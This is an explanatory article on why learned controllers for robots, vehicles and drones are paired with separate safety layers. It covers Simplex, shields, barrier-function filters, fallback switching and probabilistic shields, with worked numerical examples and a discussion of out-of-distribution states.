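# Why a learned controller needs a separate safety layer: unseen states, noisy or late sensor data, and early deployment

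## The learned controller, its control loop and the separate safety layer

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system such as a robot, car or drone. Engineers also call it a policy. At every time step, it reads the sensors and sends a command to the motors, brakes or rotors. It learns its behaviour from data or trial and error rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can predict what it will do in every situation. Many designs therefore add a safety layer, a second component that checks each command before it reaches the machine and replaces any that could lead to harm. Researchers also call this layer a shield, a safety filter or run time assurance, among other names.

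This check is kept outside the learned controller for three reasons. First, the controller may choose badly in an out-of-distribution state, one unlike those in its training data. Second, it may choose badly even in a familiar state if its sensor data are wrong or late. Third, its developers know least about it during early deployment, the period before they have tuned it on data from real use.

### The control loop

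The state is the true condition of the system and its surroundings. For a delivery vehicle in a warehouse, this includes its position and speed, the weight of its load, the wetness of the floor, and the worker who is about to step out from behind a rack. No controller has direct access to the state. Cameras, laser scanners and wheel sensors each measure part of it, with some error and delay, and software combines their readings into an observation. The observation doesn't include the worker, because the rack hides them from the sensors.

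The learned controller maps the observation to an action, such as a steering angle and a braking force. The actuators carry out the action, the vehicle responds, and the world arrives at its next state. Then the cycle starts again, typically many times a second. In symbols, if s is the state, o the observation, a the action and π the policy, then at time step t

a_t = π(o_t) and s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t),

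where f stands for the physics and w for everything the controller does not command, such as a gust of wind or another driver.

The loop matters because each action helps determine the next observation. If an image classifier mislabels one photograph, the next is unaffected, but a steering error leaves the vehicle slightly out of position, and the next action has to start from there.

### What training optimises

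In reinforcement learning, the controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of the return as R = Σ γ^t r_t, the sum of the rewards r_t over all time steps, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, an average over everything that might happen.

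Suppose a vehicle gets 1 point for each trip it finishes on time and loses 100 points for a collision. Policy A never collides, but it is so cautious that 2% of its trips finish late and get no points, so it averages 0.98 points per trip. Policy B is always on time except that it collides once in 10,000 trips, so it averages 0.9999 − 0.01, or about 0.99. Training that maximizes the average score will select policy B, which will collide about a hundred times in a million trips.

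Raising the penalty above about 200 points would reverse the ranking in this example. However, the penalty only has an effect if collisions occur in training, and a batch of 1,000 trips under policy B has a 90% chance of containing none. A penalty also discourages unsafe actions without ruling them out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, notes that even a fully trained agent, acting on its best knowledge, may still choose an unsafe action.

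The other common method is imitation. The developers record a skilled person doing the task and train the controller to reproduce that person's actions by reducing the average mismatch across the recordings. This average can also hide poor handling of rare events, but for a different reason. Good drivers rarely get into near-collisions, so the recordings contain few of them, and a controller that would handle them terribly can still have a very small average error.

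Average performance is least informative about rare harm where safety standards are strictest. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of one in a billion. The average return from any feasible number of training runs cannot be used to distinguish a controller that meets this standard from one that is a thousand times more likely to fail.

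### A second component between controller and actuators

The safety layer sits between the learned controller and the actuators in the control loop. In Hobbs and colleagues' scheme, the controller produces a desired action, and the layer uses that action and the system's state to produce the actual one. The layer's first priority is to keep the system within its safety limits. Its second is to keep the actual action as close to the desired one as those limits allow. Most of the time, it should leave the action unchanged. The intervention rate is the share of time steps at which it changes the action.

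This scheme does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller may be a neural network or a person. F-16 fighters, for example, have a safety layer that overrides the human pilot when it predicts a collision with the ground, rolling the wings level and pulling up. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain the controller without verifying the layer again, and a larger network does not make the layer harder to verify.

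The safety layer must keep the system out of harmful states and out of states from which harm is unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and driving toward it at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent the crash. The *safe set* contains the states from which the system can still avoid harm under any modelled disturbance, and a *safe action* keeps the system inside that set.

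A simple vehicle shows where the boundary lies. It travels at v = 4 m/s towards a wall and can brake at a = 2 m/s². Braking to a halt takes v/a = 2 seconds. The speed falls steadily from 4 m/s to zero, so the average speed on the way is 2 m/s, and the vehicle covers 4 m. In general the stopping distance is

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a).

At 4 m/s, the vehicle is in the safe set as long as the wall is at least 4 m away. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed to 8 m/s raises the distance to 16 m. The formula assumes that the layer's distance and speed readings are exact, that the brakes act immediately and at full strength, and that the wall doesn't move.

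### From Simplex to shields

The idea comes from industrial control engineering. In the early 1990s, factories were keeping outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. The standard protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this made upgrades difficult. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the old copies outvoted the new ones, and if they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the whole system failed. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described a solution they named the Simplex architecture. It lets the new program behave differently from the old one as long as the new program keeps the plant within stated limits. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control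 system upgrades*, applied the architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

Simplex usually has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. In a road vehicle, the fallback controller might only brake to a halt.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the job, so the final answer is always correct, however bad the fast program may be. With a physical machine, there is often no way to check that a command is the right one, so Simplex accepts a command if the resulting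 state is still one that the simple controller can handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one derived from the long-established control laws of the Boeing 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

The term "shield" comes from computer hardware verification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers circuits too complex to prove correct. One example is a traffic light controller at a crossing, whose full logic may depend on sensors, buttons and the time of day. A few rules must always hold, such as never showing green to both roads. The paper's method automatically builds a small component, the shield, that monitors the controller's inputs and outputs. The shield changes an output only if it would break a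 rule, and then as little as possible. Engineers then need to certify only the shield, or the procedure that builds it.

Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues placed a shield of this type in the reinforcement learning loop, where it acts both during and after learning. The same year, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) linked the Simplex architecture to learned controllers, arguing that such protection becomes more important as controllers adopt unverified machine learning.

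A Simplex system typically hands control to the fallback controller until the situation is safe and stable again, whereas a shield typically corrects one action and the learned controller resumes at the next time step.

### Filtering before the choice, correcting after it

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. In *pre-shielding*, the shield determines which actions are safe, and the controller chooses only from those. In *post-shielding*, the controller can choose any action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe.

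The vehicle travelling at 4 m/s is now 4.3 m from the wall. We assume that it acts every tenth of a second and can only accelerate, hold speed or brake fully. Holding speed for one step would carry it 0.4 m forward and leave 3.9 m, less than the 4 m it needs to stop. Either kind of shield would therefore make the vehicle brake fully. A pre-shield gives the controller full braking as its only option, while a post-shield waits for the controller's choice and, if that choice is to hold speed, sends full braking to the actuators instead.

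Pre-shielding needs a controller that can accept a list of safe actions. Some widely used learning algorithms have "masked" versions that can do this, and the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one, computing its shield once before training starts. The controller then makes the final choice among the safe actions, having learned something about which of them serves the task. Post-shielding places no requirements on the controller, so it is the natural option for a finished model that somebody else trained.

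During training, though, a post-shield can lead the learning algorithm to credit the wrong action. If the controller chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and the reward is good, the algorithm may attribute that reward to accelerating. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by assigning the reward to the action the shield sent. In use, most post-shields intervene only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this may make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as the controller and shield push it in opposite directions.

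Pre-shields and post-shields are closely related mathematically, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show how to convert each into the other. A post-shield can be converted into a pre-shield by listing every choice it would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield also requires a rule for what to substitute when the controller's choice is not on the list.

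### What "separate" can mean

Designers use "separate" for several different arrangements, and each removes a different shared cause of failure.

The easiest way to separate the safety layer from the controller is to write separate code for it, but if both run in the same program, one crash can stop both. A separate program helps, but the two programs may still share an operating system, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a fault there can crash the safety controller of an original Simplex design. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the safety controller and decision module on a dedicated chip. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems*, use a single chip but divide it with a hypervisor, software that runs isolated virtual machines side by side. The neural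 network runs under Linux in one virtual machine and the safety functions run in another, so the network's irregular computing times cannot delay them. This saves space, weight and power, but a chip failure would still stop both.

Giving the safety layer its own system model guards against the layer and the controller making the same mistake about the world. The system model describes how the vehicle responds to actions and how other actors may behave. Suppose engineers train the controller in a simulator with dry floors and take the layer's braking figure of 2 m/s² from the same simulator. On a wet floor, the controller will drive too fast and the layer will approve it. A braking figure measured on the real floor would not depend on the simulator's assumptions. A separate model can still have errors of its own. Physical damage can also change how the vehicle responds, and Wang, Hovakimyan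 and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may then no longer work.

A safety layer does not always have its own sensors. In the Simplex design in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive the same sensor data, so if a scanner reports 6 m when the wall is 3 m away, both use the wrong distance.

Finally, a separate team addresses mistaken assumptions. If the same engineers build the controller and the safety layer, and wrongly believe that nobody walks through the warehouse at night, they will build that belief into both, however well they isolate the code. It is hard to say how much a second team helps. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, concluded that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendation.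 Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is even more sceptical of diversity for its own sake. According to Foo's slides on the paper, dividing resources among diverse versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture, and the key is to have a simple and reliable core. On that view, a second team is most useful if it builds something much simpler than the controller, rather than a rival version of it.

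## How a safety layer decides to override an action

A safety layer needs a rule that takes the current state, the proposed action and a system model, and determines whether the action would keep the system inside the safe set. Engineers use four main designs: safety games, barrier-function filters, switching to a fallback controller, and probabilistic shields. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "shield" for a component that rejects or replaces a command, "safety filter" for one that changes it as little as possible, and "runtime assurance" for one that switches to a trusted backup. Other authors use these terms more loosely.

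### The safety game

A safety game treats the controller and its environment as opponents. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome the system model allows. The controller loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent is a worst-case assumption, so the resulting shield works whatever the wind or another driver does, as long as the model allows for it.

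The algorithm takes a list of states, the actions available in each state, the possible outcomes of each action, and the states that count as unsafe. It works backwards, first marking the unsafe states as lost. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead directly to a lost state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the safe set for this model.

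A small example can be solved by hand. A drone flies up a grid with three columns, A to C, and four rows. At each step it must move up one row, and it can either stay in its column or shift one column to the left, except in column A, where it can only go straight. A gust may then push it one column to the right, but not past column C. A building fills cell C4, and the flight ends safely in A4 or B4.

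From C3, going straight hits the building. Shifting left would take the drone to B4, but a gust can push it back into C4. C3 is therefore lost. On the second pass C2 is lost for the same reason, since a gust can hold the drone in column C, and on the third pass so is C1. The fourth pass finds nothing. From column B, shifting left leads to A or B whatever the wind does, and so does going straight from column A. The shield allows these actions:

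| Row | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | end of flight | end of flight | building |
| 3 | straight | left only | lost on pass 1 |
| 2 | straight | left only | lost on pass 2 |
| 1 | straight | left only | lost on pass 3 |

In B1, the shield blocks "straight" even though the building is three rows away and the drone would hit it only after three gusts in a row.

For each cell, the output is every action that keeps the drone in the winning region. If the grid had another column to the left of A, the drone could safely go straight or left from A, and the shield would leave that choice to the controller. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls such a strategy *maximally permissive*. It includes every other winning strategy and rules out an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023),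 which extends the method to late sensor data, explains that a shield with full information needs only the current state, not the history, and that the computation needed to solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, and in the worst case no water flows out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore bring the tank to 100. The solved game, which has 602 states, blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. This threshold follows from the tank's limit, the flow rates and the valve's minimum open time, so nobody had to write it into the rules.

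The main weakness is the size of the model. Suppose engineers divide a warehouse into 100 by 100 cells and distinguish 20 speeds and 36 headings. One vehicle then has 7.2 million possible states, and two vehicles together have about 50 trillion. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the delivery address. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

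### The barrier-function filter

A barrier function avoids the list of states by reducing safety to one number, h(x), which is zero or more whenever the state x is safe. For the vehicle approaching a wall, a natural choice is the distance that would be left over after a full stop:

h = gap − v²/(2a).

At 4 m/s, with brakes that can slow the vehicle by 2 m/s², h is the gap minus 4 m.

At each time step, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

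h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_t).

Here γ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that sets the largest fraction of the safety margin the system may use up in one step, so γ = 0.2 allows at most a fifth. It is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if h starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there at the next step, and therefore at every later one.

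Suppose the vehicle acts every tenth of a second and the controller proposes to hold its speed at 4 m/s. If the filter brakes at b m/s² instead, the margin after one step is

h_next = h − 0.4 + 0.205b − 0.0025b².

Without braking, the vehicle uses up 0.4 m of margin. Full braking, b = 2, leaves the margin exactly as it was. Solving for the gentlest braking that meets the condition gives:

| Gap | Margin h | Braking with γ = 0.2 | Braking with γ = 1 |
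|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2 m | none | none |
| 5 m | 1 m | 0.99 m/s² | none |
| 4.3 m | 0.3 m | 1.69 m/s² | 0.49 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 m | 2.00 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |

With γ = 1, the filter does nothing until the last moment. With γ = 0.2, it starts to brake just inside 6 m and brakes harder as the margin shrinks. The ride is smoother with γ = 0.2, but the filter overrides the controller in many states that are still safe.

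In many systems, finding the closest permitted action is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. A safety layer must finish on time, but general-purpose solvers don't guarantee how many steps they will take. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact method for safety layers with one safety condition and limits on each actuator. For n actuator commands, the method needs at most 2n steps of its main calculation, or n if the proposed action is already within the actuators' limits.

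The shape of the safe region can make the problem harder. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows that, when time moves in steps, the problem has the convenient form only if h is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. The braking margin is concave, but the distance to a pillar that the vehicle can pass on either side is not, so the calculation for the pillar may be too slow for real-time use.

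The main weakness is the difficulty of finding h. If an engineer used only the distance to the wall as h, a vehicle 1 m away and travelling at 4 m/s would have a positive h but no way to avoid the crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists three requirements for the guarantee: h must meet the barrier condition within the actuators' limits, the optimisation must have a solution at every state along the way, and the certified region must contain no failure states. All three follow from the stopping-distance formula for a vehicle on a straight track, but no such formula is readily available for a walking robot.

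### Switching to a fallback controller

The third design needs a fallback controller, such as full braking, and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as standing still. It doesn't need a full list of states or a formula for h. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of this design.

The simplest method is *model predictive shielding*. At each time step, the layer simulates the learned controller for one step and the fallback controller after that. If the simulated path avoids harm and ends in the indefinitely safe set, the layer lets the learned controller act. Otherwise, it runs the fallback controller. If the layer approves one action but rejects the next, it can follow the recovery path it checked when it approved the first.

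For the vehicle at 4 m/s and 4.3 m from the wall, holding speed for one more step would leave too little room to stop, so the layer switches to full braking. It can only choose between two controllers, so it cannot brake partially. A barrier-function filter with γ = 1 would have braked at only 0.49 m/s².

Model predictive shielding can also reject a good plan because the fallback manoeuvre is poor. Suppose the vehicle is 3 m from a pillar and the learned controller is about to steer around it. Steering would work, but model predictive shielding overrules it because the fallback controller brakes in a straight line and would hit the pillar. Kim and colleagues regard this as a general source of excess caution, because these filters test whether the backup manoeuvre is possible even when the proposed plan might be safe without it. A version named gatekeeper reduces the problem by searching for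 the latest time at which the fallback controller could safely take over. It can approve the steering plan if braking would be safe once the vehicle has passed the pillar. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned controller act wherever model predictive shielding does, and sometimes where it does not. However, gatekeeper has to predict the learned controller's actions further ahead.

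The third version, the backup barrier function, combines the first two. It sets h to the smallest safety margin along the predicted fallback path, then sends the permitted action closest to the one the learned controller proposed, rather than the fallback action.

All three need a model that can predict the path. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn that model from data using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. The range is usually wider where the model has little data. For each step of the recovery, the shield predicts a region that should contain the system. It lets the learned controller act only if every region lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a set where the fallback controller is known to work.

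In simulation, this shield had no safety violations at the end of training in any of ten environments. In seven of them, it also earned the highest average reward among the fully safe methods. Violations did occur early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. The method also requires engineers to already have a fallback controller and a set of states in which that controller works.

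The tenth environment, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling, shows how much depends on that set. The fallback controller could balance the robot only near one upright position, so the shield intervened at all 1,000 time steps and the learned controller never controlled the robot. The robot never fell and earned the full score for staying upright.

### Probabilistic shields

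The first three designs usually try to rule out harm entirely. In some situations, this leaves the controller with nothing it can do. For example, a drone that must be safe against any possible behaviour of other aircraft may have to stay on the ground. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the risk of harm after taking it stays below a threshold. It uses the safety-game model with a probability for each outcome.

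The shield calculates the lowest risk that the controller could still achieve from each state. If p_n(s) is the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps, then

p_n(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) p_{n−1}(s′).

The shield averages the remaining risk over the possible outcomes of each action and chooses the action with the lowest average. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends calculating this risk over a limited number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because even a tiny risk at each step is almost certain to lead to a failure if the system runs forever.

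Suppose gusts in the drone example are independent and occur at 5% of steps. From C3, the drone's lowest possible risk of crashing is 5%. From C2, it would take two gusts in a row to crash the drone, so the risk is 0.25%, and from C1 it is about 1 in 8,000. With a threshold of 1%, the shield lets the drone go straight from B1 and B2 but not from B3, where one gust would push it into the building. The safety game had blocked going straight from all three cells.

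#### Why a limit on each step may not limit the whole run

The shield's weak point is that it calculates risk only from the present state onwards. If the drone survives a risky action, the shield no longer counts that risk and can allow another risky action.

Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages, each with a 10% chance of failure. The controller can avoid the first two risks but not the third. Suppose the limit for the run is 20%. Taking the first risk would give a total of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, provided the controller avoids the second, so a threshold shield allows it. If the controller survives, it again faces one optional risk and one unavoidable risk, for a total of 19%, so the shield allows the second risk too. A controller that takes both has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of failure, which is above the limit. The gap can be much larger over longer runs. A controller that takes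 a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

The same paper's experiments show this problem in practice. In a simulated power-management task with an intended 1% limit on the probability of failure, a reward-seeking controller had a 48% probability of failing. A step-by-step shield, which limited how much risk each action could add, left that probability unchanged. A history-based shield, which took the run so far into account, lowered it to 1% and still allowed 79% of actions. In a drone delivery task with a 20% limit, the risk reached 24% with the step-by-step shield and 20% with the history-based shield, which allowed 66% of actions. A zero-risk shield kept the risk at zero but allowed only 21% of actions.

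Heck and colleagues prove that for risk limits between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield, even one that keeps a history, can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable controller alone. Suppose the risk limit is 50%, and a system is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A controller that would take the fatal action in only one room is acceptable, but one that would take it in both is not. In any single run, the shield observes what the controller does in only one room. Allowing the fatal action in both rooms would permit a controller that always fails, while blocking it in either room would interfere with an acceptable controller. Shields that rule out harm entirely don't have this problem, since the fatal action is unacceptable in either room.

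One safe but strict solution is to divide the allowed risk among the steps in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield gives each step a small tolerance, and the tolerances add up to no more than the limit for the run. For the hopping robot, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps gives a total risk of at most 10%. If the controller takes no risk on a step, that step's share goes unused, so the shield is stricter than the limit requires.

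### Why the controller's familiarity does not matter

None of these checks tests whether the learned controller has seen the state before. Suppose a controller trained in empty aisles encounters a fallen pallet and proposes to hold its speed. The vehicle's stopping distance does not depend on that training, so if the layer has the right distance to the pallet, it will reject the action just as it would in front of a wall. Gatekeeper does run the learned controller in simulation, but only to predict where its actions would lead.

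*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that collects possible actions from several sources, including a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A learned predictor ranks the actions by expected progress and risk, and a fixed check of the robot's geometry, joint limits and braking removes those that break its constraints. The design rule is that the ranking can change which permitted action the robot takes but cannot make a forbidden action permitted, however badly the learned parts perform. In simulated tests, the predictor missed 14% of collisions, which would be a poor result if it were the only safeguard.

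The safety layer's independence from the controller has limits. Zhong and colleagues point out that their rule does not cover hazards missing from the robot's model, and the same applies when the model is out of date. The layer must also either receive the true state or, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its observations. If engineers learn the layer's model from data, as Goodall and Belardinelli do, the layer can encounter states unlike that data, even though the controller's own training data is irrelevant to the layer's decision. If its uncertainty estimates are sound, a Gaussian process can assign greater uncertainty to such states, so that the layer uses the fallback controller more often.

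An unfamiliar state can still reduce performance. If the controller proposes poor actions, the safety layer will override it more often, and the vehicle may stay safe but make no progress.

### Excess caution and lost reward

Planning for the worst case becomes restrictive when other objects move. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* considers an obstacle that can move one cell per step. After three steps it could be in any of 25 cells, which is more than half the cells in the small grids used in that paper's experiments, so a shield that must avoid all of them has few routes left.

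The same paper tested what happens when a new obstacle blocks a route that the controller learned in training. Without a shield, the simulated robot crashed. With a shield that replaced unsafe actions with "stop", it stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there indefinitely, because the controller kept proposing the same blocked move. With a shield that also simulated different safe actions one step ahead, the robot found a way around, on paths about 6% longer than the best possible. Looking two steps ahead cut the extra length to about 5%, but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

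Allowing a small risk can greatly change the route. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated delivery task in which wind displaced a drone on 5% of moves. A shield with a risk threshold of zero sent the drone around the buildings, which lowered its reward. Thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Controllers with these thresholds learned faster and earned more reward than those with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

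Some of the lost reward comes from adding the filter only after the controller is trained. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller trained with a perfect filter in place can, in the long run, get as much reward as the best controller that never breaks the safety limits. A perfect filter blocks only actions that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. A controller that takes dangerous shortcuts might still get more reward, but the designers have chosen to give that up.

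Real filters are rarely perfect. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact calculation does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Their simulated tasks had more than 40 observation variables, so they used neural networks to approximate the safe set and the fallback controller. A filter that relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe reduced violations but did not eliminate them. A filter that simulated the fallback manoeuvre until the robot stopped had no violations in two tasks with five training runs each. Controllers trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final reward of those trained without one. This is good evidence that filtering need not reduce reward, though it comes from a simulated wheeled robot among fixed obstacles. It is less relevant to an engineer who has bought a finished controller and cannot retrain it, because these controllers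 were trained with the filter in place.

### When no safe action is left

If a safe set is correct and the system starts inside it, a safe action always exists. In practice, the system may start outside the set, a disturbance may exceed the modelled limits, or the designer's conditions may contradict one another.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the last case. For a vehicle that can only speed up or slow down, each safety condition sets a minimum or maximum acceleration. An action can satisfy every condition only if these bounds and the actuators' limits overlap. At a gap of 4.3 m and with the filter's setting γ at 0.2, the wall condition requires braking of at least 1.69 m/s². If a vehicle close behind makes braking above 1.2 m/s² unsafe, the filter has no solution. With γ = 1, the wall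 condition requires only 0.49 m/s², so the conflict comes from the choice of γ, not the physics. The paper shows how to find suitable settings before deployment for a class of linear systems, and how to identify conflicts that no setting will remove.

The layer must send a command to the actuators even when it finds no safe action. A barrier-function filter often includes a *slack* term, which lets it break the safety condition at a penalty while still respecting the actuators' limits. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* warns that using slack does not prove that no safe action existed, because whether the filter uses it also depends on the size of the penalty. When a solver returns no answer, either no safe action exists or the solver failed to find one, and Autenrieb and colleagues designed their method partly to tell these cases apart. Other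 shields take the least risky action available or a fixed one, such as braking or landing.

When none of the candidate actions passes the check, the robot in Zhong and colleagues' system first tries to stop safely. If that does not resolve the problem, it backs up to its last state with a permitted action, then searches a larger set of candidates, and finally asks a person to take over. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting how often the robot uses each response alongside its collision rate, because a robot that constantly stops can have a low collision rate while doing no useful work.

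## States the controller never saw in training

A safety layer can judge an action regardless of how the controller was trained, but the quality of the proposed actions depends on that training. An *out-of-distribution state* is one that the process behind the training data would almost never have produced. If p_train(s) is the probability of state s under that process, s is out of distribution when p_train(s) falls below a small threshold. Engineers have to choose the threshold and decide which differences from the training data matter. A new scratch on a warehouse floor produces images that no camera has recorded before, but it doesn't change the right action. A wet floor can look almost exactly like a dry one and require a much lower speed.

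### Where unfamiliar states come from

Sometimes the workplace changes after training, such as when the company moves its racks or somebody knocks the camera bracket. The training data then no longer match the workplace, but new recordings will make them match again.

In other cases, training never covered the region. Skilled drivers don't get wedged against a rack, so their recordings contain no examples of backing out. A reinforcement learning controller can have a similar gap if it finds a good route early and stops trying others. More recordings of ordinary driving won't help, because they won't include these states either. Engineers have to create the states on purpose, usually in a simulator.

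The model may also have learned a region badly even though the data included it. Strictly speaking, a state in that region is not out of distribution, but the failure looks the same from outside. Training reduces the average error, so a few images of fallen pallets among a million may barely change the network. The network may also rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right action in the recordings.

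*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that helps to separate the effects of missing data from those of bad learning. The researchers trained models on four pairs of tasks, with 16 demonstrations of each task on a real robot arm. In one pair, the tasks were to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. They then swapped the tasks and asked the robot, for example, to rotate the banana. Each trial earned one point for going to the right object, one for making the right movement and one for finishing the task. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, scored 95.8% on the original tasks and 38.2% on the swapped ones. A robot that always chose the right object and then did the wrong thing would score 33%, and in most swapped trials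 π0.5 did make the movement it had learned for that object.

The lack of swapped tasks in the demonstrations is only part of the explanation, because the researchers' own model, w²VLA, learned from the same demonstrations and scored 91.7% on the swapped tasks. It handles the object's location and the requested movement in separate stages. During training, the researchers also randomly hid much of the visual detail, which made it harder for the model to tie a movement to an object's appearance.

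### Why the controller acts anyway

π0.5 outputs only movements, so nothing in its output marked the wrong ones as guesses. A neural network is a fixed formula that multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and passes them through simple functions. The formula gives an answer for any input of the right size. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are good on the training data, but places no direct requirement on the answers elsewhere. Unless engineers add one, there is no output for "unfamiliar".

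Some controllers do output a probability for each option, but it can be highest where the data are thinnest. Suppose a network judges whether a floor is dry from its brightness x, measured from the midpoint between typical wet and dry floors, and has learned

P(dry) = 1/(1 + e^(−3x)).

In training, x was always between −1 and 1, so the probability never went above 95%. Then sunlight reflecting off a puddle gives x = 5. The formula returns 99.99997%, and the vehicle drives onto the wet floor at full speed. Many networks are made of pieces, each a straight-line function of the input. Far enough from the training data, the last piece continues, so the scores behind the probabilities can keep growing.

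Many vision-language-action models instead start from random numbers, called noise, and reshape them in several steps into a short sequence of movements. This process also produces a complete sequence for every image. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, found that the same noise pushed the movements in a similar direction across different images and instructions, both in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia. The average of the noise and the resulting deviation had an alignment of 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7, where 1 means perfect alignment. Part of each movement therefore comes from the noise rather than from the scene in front of the robot.

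### How one mistake leads to the next

Each action helps determine the next state, so a controller's own mistakes can lead it to an unfamiliar state even if the environment has not changed since training.

Suppose a controller imitates a skilled driver and, in the states that the driver visits, picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. After the first mistake, the vehicle may be in a state outside the recordings, where ε no longer applies. In the worst case, every later action is wrong too. If a run has T steps and the first mistake comes at step t, up to T − t + 1 steps are wrong. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

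ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

For long runs, this bound is roughly εT²/2, so it grows with the square of the run length. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the controller takes ten actions a second, a ten-second run has at most about 0.5 wrong steps on average, and a 100-second run has at most about 50.

The bound describes the worst case, and in many tasks the controller does better than this. Human drivers also drift a little, so their recordings include small corrections. A controller that drifts slightly in a wide aisle is still in states similar to those in its training data.

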